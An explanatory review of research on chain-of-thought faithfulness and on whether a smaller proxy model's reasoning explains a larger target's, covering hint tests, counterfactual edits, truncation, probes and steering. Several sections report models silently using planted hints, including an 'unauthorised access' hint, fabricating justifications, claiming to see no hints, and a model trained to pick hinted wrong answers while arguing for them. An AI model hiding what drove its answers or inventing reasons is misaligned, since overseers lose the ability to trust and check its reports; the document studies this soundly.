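# Can a small model's reasoning faithfully explain a larger model's?

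## What does it mean for a small model to explain a larger one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. The largest ones are hard to examine because some companies keep theirs closed, every query costs money, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer is often hidden from users. Researchers and companies therefore use a second model, usually a smaller one, and treat what it writes, or what they find inside it, as an explanation of the larger model. The model being explained is the *target model*, and the one used to explain it is the *proxy model*. A proxy can be cheap to run, write fluently and get the answer right, yet still be wrong about how the target reached it.

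### How a language model produces an answer

The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with one another and with the model's *weights* (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training, and sends new lists to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the model's *activations*. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation, called a *pass*, to get the next token.

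Nobody writes a language model's procedure by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, says that models perform billions of computations for every word they write, and that their developers do not understand how they do most of what they do.

Many models now write a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. It helps because later passes take the written steps as input, so a partial result can serve again. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, gives the scheme in two lines, with x for the question, r for the reasoning and y for the answer:

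r ~ p(r | x), and then y ~ p(y | x, r)

The model draws the reasoning r from a probability distribution that depends on the question, then draws the answer from one that depends on both the question and r. The second line allows the reasoning to influence the answer but doesn't require it to, and neither line requires r to report what happened in the activations. Training may not require this either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a set format. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

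### Four kinds of proxy

A *stand-in* runs in the target's place, and the investigator explains the stand-in. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses stand-ins to find which parts of a prompt drive the answers of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. Without the weights, an investigator can only alter the prompt many times and watch how the answers change. Each explanation takes about 1,000 altered prompts, so explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. The paper instead runs the altered prompts through small, freely downloadable Qwen and Llama models and uses the resulting word scores to explain GPT-4o's answers. It does so only after a statistical check on the task as a whole, and only for inputs on which both models give the same answer.

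A *student* is a proxy that developers train to imitate the target's outputs or its written reasoning, a process called *distillation*. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with its full R1 model, which has 671 billion. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* recommends these students as a resource for understanding how models with long chains of thought work. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that they focus on the thinking mechanisms of DeepSeek-R1, but they ran their experiments on its students. They found directions in the students' activations that make a student abandon its current approach more or less often. One caption attributes such a direction to DeepSeek-R1 itself, although the team steered only the students. R1's weights are public, so the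 team presumably used students because an 8-billion-parameter model is far easier to study internally.

An *outside explainer* sees only the target's text and writes a reason for it or a summary of it. One example is the model that summarizes Claude's reasoning for customers of Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get at most a summary, written by a different model from the one they queried. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse.

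An *activation reader* is a model trained to describe the target's activations in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took activations, which are lists of numbers, from the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and fed them to a second model at the point where a word would normally enter. If a direction in the target responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the reader should write something like "city names". Where the two models use lists of different lengths, a learned linear map converts one into the other. Their readers ranged from a copy of the target to a 70-billion-parameter model, so a proxy need not be the smaller of the two. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant in which one copy of Claude puts an activation into words and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The training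 score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

### The two links

Anyone who reads a proxy's chain of thought and concludes that the target reasoned the same way assumes two links. *Link one* is between the proxy's stated reasoning and its actual computation. *Link two* is between the proxy's computation and the target's.

A model's explanation can misdescribe its own computation. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when Anthropic traced the model's activations, it found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined its last digit. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

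With Claude as the target, two proxies could mislead a reader in the same way for different reasons. The first adds by the same parallel paths as Claude but writes that it carried the 1, so link two holds and link one fails. The second does carry the 1 and says so. Its report on itself is accurate, but it computes the sum differently from Claude, so link two fails. Both proxies answer 95 and give the same explanation, so the reader forms the same false belief about Claude. A third proxy could break both links and still describe Claude correctly, if it carried digits but wrote that it combined an estimate with a last digit.

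The second link tends to get less attention, perhaps because matching answers look like evidence for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare a substitute model to a model organism in biology. Researchers study a manageable organism and draw conclusions about another, relying on a similarity that people often question but seldom test. Šekrst and Geld argue that comparing outputs cannot test for such a similarity, because two different mechanisms could produce the same output in every case.

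How much rests on each link depends on the kind of proxy and on what the investigator does with it.

| Proxy | Link one | Link two |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Needed if its written reasoning is the explanation | Needed |
| Student | Needed if its written reasoning is the explanation | Needed |
| Outside explainer | Not needed; its text has to be true of the target | Not needed |
| Activation reader | Not needed; its text has to be true of the target's activations | Not needed |

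Investigators can avoid relying on link one by ignoring what the proxy writes. Venhoff's team examined the students' activations, and Liu's team altered prompts and recorded the effect. Either method has to describe the proxy correctly, which is a separate problem, and link two still has to hold.

An outside explainer's output is a direct claim about the target. A summary of the target's reasoning is true or false however the summarising model produced it, so that model's inner workings matter only as a source of mistakes. But a summary can match the target's chain of thought while the chain of thought doesn't match the target's computation. This is the failure from the addition example, now occurring inside the target. An activation reader avoids this problem because it starts from the activations, though its output can still be false. Anthropic reports that its readers sometimes include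 details that are absent from the conversation. Those errors are easy to catch against the transcript, but false claims about internal reasoning are harder to check.

### Faithful, plausible and related terms

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions: an explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. When Claude explains how it did an addition with "I carried the 1", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination, because the judge will rely on it.

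An explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

*Fidelity* is how often an explanation or a proxy predicts the target's outputs. A proxy that gives the target's answer on 93 questions out of 100 has a fidelity of 93% on those questions, regardless of how it reaches its answers. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found this assumption, often unstated, behind many published tests, along with two others. The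 Prediction Assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation that changes completely between two near-identical inputs is suspect. The Linearity Assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. It underlies the practice of highlighting important words and the test of erasing those words to see whether the decision changes.

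Jacovi and Goldberg collected these assumptions from the literature without defending them. Inferring link two from matching answers requires the Model Assumption, which is false as a general claim, because a pocket calculator and Claude both get 95 but compute it differently.

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) separates forward simulation, where the observer predicts the output for the input that the explanation accompanies, from counterfactual simulation, where the observer predicts the output for a changed version of that input, called a *counterfactual*. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example of counterfactual simulation in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins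 can fly too. They score an explanation by its precision, the share of counterfactuals on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer.

GPT-4, a leading model at the time, answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led readers to predict the wrong answer to the second question. Across their tests, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility. Conversely, a printout of a model's raw weights is perfectly faithful, but no human could predict anything from it.

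Chen's team classifies simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human does the predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes simulatability as shifting attention from internal faithfulness to usefulness. The second description seems safer when one model explains another, because an observer can predict a model well from a rule that the model never uses.

A *post-hoc rationale* is a justification written for an answer that was already settled. In Chen's experiments, it is the explanation a model writes after giving its answer. Order is only a rough guide, because a post-hoc rationale can also appear before the answer. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard problem and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

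### Degrees of faithfulness, and the lack of an answer key

An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and there will always be some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive because every method fails it, and they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. Both links should be judged by degree in this way, and their failures can add up. If each link held on 90 of the same 100 questions, both would hold together on between 80 and 90.

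Those numbers are hard to measure because no one can read a model's true reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. Human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Sun notes that every existing test of faithfulness relies on an indirect measure with its own assumptions. In Sun's experiments, training a model to do better on one such measure did not consistently improve its results on the others.

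The closest researchers can get to observing a model's reasoning directly is to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes accordingly. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found activity that seemed to represent Texas, and replaced it with the pattern for California. Claude's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this as the best standard available, but caution that the researchers found the Texas pattern using a more readable network trained to imitate Claude. The pattern therefore belongs to that network, although the changed answer came from Claude itself.

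## Does a model's stated reasoning mention what changed its answer?

Tracing activations, as Anthropic did for Claude's addition, is slow, and outsiders can't do it on a closed model. Researchers more often test link one by changing something in the input, checking whether the answer changes, and reading the chain of thought to see if it mentions what they changed. Many published papers assume that models would pass such tests. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

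### The hint test

The most common version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the option that the cue points to.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the cue.

The score is the percentage of switched answers, rather than of all answers, for which the model's reasoning mentions the cue. A model that follows only one cue in a hundred and doesn't mention it therefore scores 0%.

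Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that wrote a chain of thought only when prompted to. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Turpin's team used cues that included patterns in the position of the right answers and statements attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the cues, but their chains of thought didn't mention them. In another task, the models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous story, and the team added weak evidence about each person. According to Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) in *Walk the Talk?*, the team did this so that a model could make a stereotyped choice and cite the weak evidence as its reason. Turpin's team found that models did make stereotyped choices and justify them with the weak evidence.

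Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length in writing, also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In April 2025 a team at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by adding hints to questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, giving the answer, and leaving the model to decide whether to use it. Averaged over the types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude did so in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.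 The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

The team suspected that a model which needs its chain of thought would put more of its real reasoning there. They trained a version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems where writing out the reasoning helps, then repeated the test on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The mention rate at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA relative to its starting value, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

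Step 3 has a weak point, because a model can switch to the hinted answer without using the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 GPQA questions twice with no hint. Of the 52 that Claude got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, the test would have counted those 16 as hidden use of the hint. Anthropic's study corrects for guessing evenly among all the options, but METR points out that a model may guess only between the two or three it hasn't ruled out. The published mention rates are therefore probably somewhat too low.

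### Newer models and cues from tools

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. All the hints pointed to wrong options, which a model is less likely to reach by chance. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted little of the difference.

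These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are poor evidence that models have improved since 2025, because R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in this one and 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and the newer DeepSeek model did better than R1 in it.

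Even within the study, the rate depends heavily on the counting method. A second method, which searched each chain for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, Claude Sonnet 4's judgments gave a rate of 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any chain that mentioned the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the published figures, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, which does not support Young's claim that the ranking of models is stable across the two. Young's finding that models are least open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, also does not hold under the second method, where the professor hints have the highest rate of all.

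Young also counted keywords in the chains of thought and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the chains referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The keyword counts are rough, but a gap of this size would matter to an outside explainer that sees only the target's final answers.

In all these tests the cue sits in the user's message. A model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and web pages through tools, and any of these can influence its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with the same text placed either in the user's message or in a tool's output. In one scenario, a county board is to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals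 the user's political leaning. In some versions a summary stated the preference outright, and in others the model had to infer it from raw material such as an email thread.

The team counted a chain of thought as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. By this measure, all 15 models were less open about cues from tools than from users, and less open about implied preferences than stated ones. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

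OLMo's 77 points exaggerate the problem, because that model seldom followed cues from tools in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also report the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without a recorded decision:

unrecorded following = F × (1 − V)

Here F is the share of cued answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision. On this measure, tool cues are still worse than user cues for every model, by 3 to 21 points. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed user cues without recording it.

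The control here is looser than in the hint test. The team kept a case only if the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but each question has two sides, so some answers will match the user's side by chance. In those cases, the cue had no influence for the model to report. If cues from tools change answers less often, chance matches make up a larger share of the total, which could produce part of the gap.

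### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

A chain of thought that never mentions the professor is incomplete, but what it does say could still be true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways models deceive, separates omission from fabrication, where the explanation doesn't reflect the actual processing. It adds a third failure, in which every statement is valid but the emphasis misleads. The hint test counts omissions, but on its own it can't show whether the reasons the model did write down were real.

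Zaman and Srivastava's main objection, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that the hint test treats omission as unfaithfulness, although every explanation leaves something out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Those measures have assumptions of their own, so this is stronger evidence that the tests disagree than that the chains are faithful. However, a chain could omit the hint and still be partly accurate as an explanation. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. The written steps would then lead to the answer, with the hint influencing each one slightly.

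The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that people overstate what unfaithfulness implies for AI safety. As Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and produce less expressive explanations than a chain of thought. People also leave out much of what influenced them when they explain a decision, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop reading chains of thought, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether one particular cue decided one particular answer.

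Some of the evidence shows models giving false reasons as well as omitting the real ones. False reasons are harder for a reader to allow for than gaps because they make an explanation look complete. Anthropic trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this over 99% of the time and, in most of the settings, mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. It often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a question asks what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish is correct. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one.

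METR replies that hint tests use cues so simple that the model doesn't need to write about them. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than an account of what influenced the model's answer, and expects it to be informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) offers some support for the point about simple cues. Adding a cue left the number of steps in the chains of thought about the same, but far fewer of those steps affected the answer.

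To test the idea, METR collected mathematics problems that a model failed ten times out of ten, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from a clue. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Easy clues gave the answer directly, while harder ones gave it indirectly, for example as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought for a given model if that model solved it 1% of the time or less when it had to answer immediately.

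METR also relaxed the standard, passing a chain of thought if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. If the model writes that it dreamed the result of 8 × 2 and then adds 7, its chain fails the usual test because it doesn't mention the clue, but it passes METR's. Among 21,272 runs whose clues required written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed. METR also had OpenAI's o3 try to detect clue use from the problems and the chains of thought, without seeing the clues. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the chains often didn't mention.

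Detection may have been easier because the prompts pushed the models hard to use the clues, and because the runs with and without clues came from different prompts. But the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss. It supports using the reasoning for monitoring, where someone knows what kind of behaviour to look for and only has to notice it. Someone who wants an explanation would still get a false account of where the numbers in the dream example came from. METR also concedes that simple influences may never appear in the text, such as when a model considers a protected characteristic while reviewing a résumé.

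### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Hints and clues are artificial, and a model might behave differently without them. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions by asking both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If a model answers Yes to both or No to both, at least one of its chains of thought supports a false answer.

When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it reasons correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered Yes, but it answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example for that question, it reasons that "south of" means little for places on different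 continents. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, but a model that was really following the first would have used it again and answered Yes to the second question.

The full test covered 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 models, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The model's answers to that type of question also had to lean towards Yes or No overall, and that lean had to be towards the wrong answer on the version it did worse on.

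| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

R1 left out the hint in 61% of cases in Anthropic's test and failed on 0.37% of pairs in this one. These figures don't conflict, because the hint test counts only answers that a cue has already changed, while this test counts every pair, including the many that a model gets right. This test also misses any hidden influence that doesn't lead to a contradiction. But Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of their questions are still ambiguous after filtering, so differences between models with failure rates well below 2% are weak evidence.

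A rival explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, so its stated reasoning is honest but based on faulty recall. Many of the unfaithful pairs fit this explanation. In the typical model, 52% of them differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. But in about 18%, the model cited the same facts both times and changed the argument, as with the river, which faulty recall can't explain. The team also found early evidence that the lean towards Yes or No is partly present in the activations before the model starts to reason.

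The same paper reports a different kind of false statement in proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct final answer. The chain of thought contains no such examination. When the team showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, the model judged it invalid.

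### Changing one concept at a time

Arcuschin's test can show that a stated reason is wrong, but not what the real reason was. Matton and colleagues get closer to that by editing one concept in a question at a time. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. If age and skills had determined its answer, GPT-3.5 should still have chosen the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. None of its explanations, before or after the swap, mentioned gender.

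To do this systematically, a second model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one of them is altered or removed. Each concept then gets two scores. The causal effect, CE, is the average distance between the model's answers to the edited questions and its answers to the original:

CE(x, C) = average over edits c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

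Here x is the question, C the concept and Y the answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The other score, EE, is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept mattered. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. It approaches 1 when the model mostly cites concepts that affected its answer, and can be negative when the model mostly cites concepts that didn't.

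Unlike the hint test, this score penalises a false cause as well as a missing one. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude on the medical set), so the order of the models means little.

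One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the story was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the story was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of income seems to have triggered the refusal, probably through safety training, but the explanations did not mention its effect.

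In a medical question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, arrives at hospital alert but severely underweight, and refuses treatment. Claude has to choose her long-term care. Of all the concepts in the question, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (CE 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had a CE of 0.07.

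## Does the answer depend on the reasoning that is written down?

Editing the question, as Matton's team did, shows which parts of it influenced the answer, but not whether the written reasoning had an influence of its own. To test that, researchers keep the question fixed and change the chain of thought. If the model gets its answer from the written steps, damaging them should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the steps may be a post-hoc rationale, or the model may have detected the damage and corrected for it.

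### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

1. Cut the reasoning short. The team deletes everything after a given sentence and asks for the answer at once. If the deleted sentences were doing the work, the answer should often change.
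2. Insert a mistake. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it is wrong, and the target continues its reasoning from there. If the target relies on the text, its answer should go wrong too.
3. Paraphrase. A model that can't see the question rewords the start of the chain, and the target continues. A model could in principle hide useful information in its choice of words, and rewording would then lower its accuracy. If the plain meaning does the work, accuracy should hold.
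4. Replace the chain with filler. The target gets rows of dots instead of sentences. Every extra token gives a model another pass, so a longer text might help whatever it says. In that case the dots should raise accuracy as well.

In one question from the second test, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%, the correct option. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Since 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%, the model was not falling back on an answer it already had.

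The first test produces a curve. Suppose a model writes four sentences for each of 100 questions, and an investigator counts how many answers match the original when the model sees only part of its chain. These are invented figures for two sets of questions:

| Sentences kept | Same answer, set A | Same answer, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 95 |
| 1 | 45 | 96 |
| 2 | 55 | 97 |
| 3 | 80 | 99 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

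The first row shows how often the model reaches the same answer with no reasoning at all. In set B the curve is nearly flat, so the chain hardly ever changes the answer. In set A it starts low and climbs late, so most answers depend on the later sentences. Lanham's team condenses each curve into the area above it. For set A the shortfalls from 100% are 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.20 and 0. Averaging each neighbouring pair and multiplying by the width of a step gives

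area = 0.25 × (0.575 + 0.50 + 0.325 + 0.10) = 0.375

For set B, the area is about 0.03. A larger area means more of the answers depended on the text. The end of the curve needs some caution, because the model's final sentences almost always contain its answer. A rise from 80 to 100 may show only that the model can copy an answer it has just written.

The real areas varied widely between tasks:

| Questions | Area, cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
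|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the three sets with the smallest areas, which all cover school science, it did so less than 10% of the time. On LogiQA, the answers depended on the reasoning but accuracy rose by only one point, so the reasoning must have spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected.

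Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and the dots didn't raise it on any task. So for this model, at least, neither a hidden code nor the extra passes explain why reasoning helped. Lanham and colleagues also found that smaller models often relied on their written reasoning more than larger ones did.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

If a chain of thought is a post-hoc rationale, the model should already represent the answer internally before it writes the first sentence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for this early answer in five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

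The team used a *probe*, a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and computed

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average activation over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and μ_no is the average over those it answered "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely its activation points in the direction w. We measure the probe's success by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

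The AUC was at least 0.98 in every model for anachronisms and social judgements, but ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic, which fits the idea that the models worked out those answers while writing.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In one of Cox's own results, for example, the probe predicted almost perfectly the answers that Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions about anachronisms after reasoning. The model sometimes gave a different answer when it had to respond directly, and it got 75% of the questions right without reasoning and 87% with it. The prompts for the two conditions differed, which may account for some of the gap. Cox and colleagues think the probe picks up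 a general concept such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer.

To test whether the direction has any effect, the team *steered* the models, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative one towards no. For comparison, the team also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers in every model and task, but the random pushes also changed a fair number, up to about half, as would be expected if the model had started guessing.

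The steered models then wrote reasoning for their new answers. One called a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible and supported that answer with an invented premise, that he is a basketball player. Another correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stall, but wrongly concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

These clear-cut cases are a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers, GPT-5-mini found 47 with a false premise and a valid conclusion, and 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 108 had both faults, so strong steering often seems to have damaged the reasoning rather than redirected it. The team also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so in the limes case steering could have changed only the last few words, with no early decision involved.

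Results for models trained to reason at length are mixed. Cox's team tried the same method on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Except on anachronisms, the probe was weaker than in the other models, and steering had almost no effect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, although random guesses would match about half the time.

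At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the steering direction. Steering in an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none. In one case the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it still wrote that the request was about playing music and not about volume, but then used the volume tool as if it were a play command and set the volume to 100. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on this benchmark, two judge models both judged that most of the chains invented facts or wishes to justify the call. In other cases the model wrote much more than without steering but kept its original decision.

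Esakkiraja's team did not steer GPT-OSS 20B, because it routes each token through only some of its parts and would need a different steering technique. But their probes could detect its tool decisions early. The steering in Cox's experiment may therefore have failed more because of the method than because of how that model reasons.

### Known early, but not necessarily final

A model can have an answer before it writes any reasoning and still change it when the written reasoning contradicts it. Cox and colleagues showed this with two further tests, using questions that the models had answered correctly. In one they replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, and in the other with a similar chain containing an error that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, removing the chain changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, depending on the model, while the wrong chain changed 52% to 78%.

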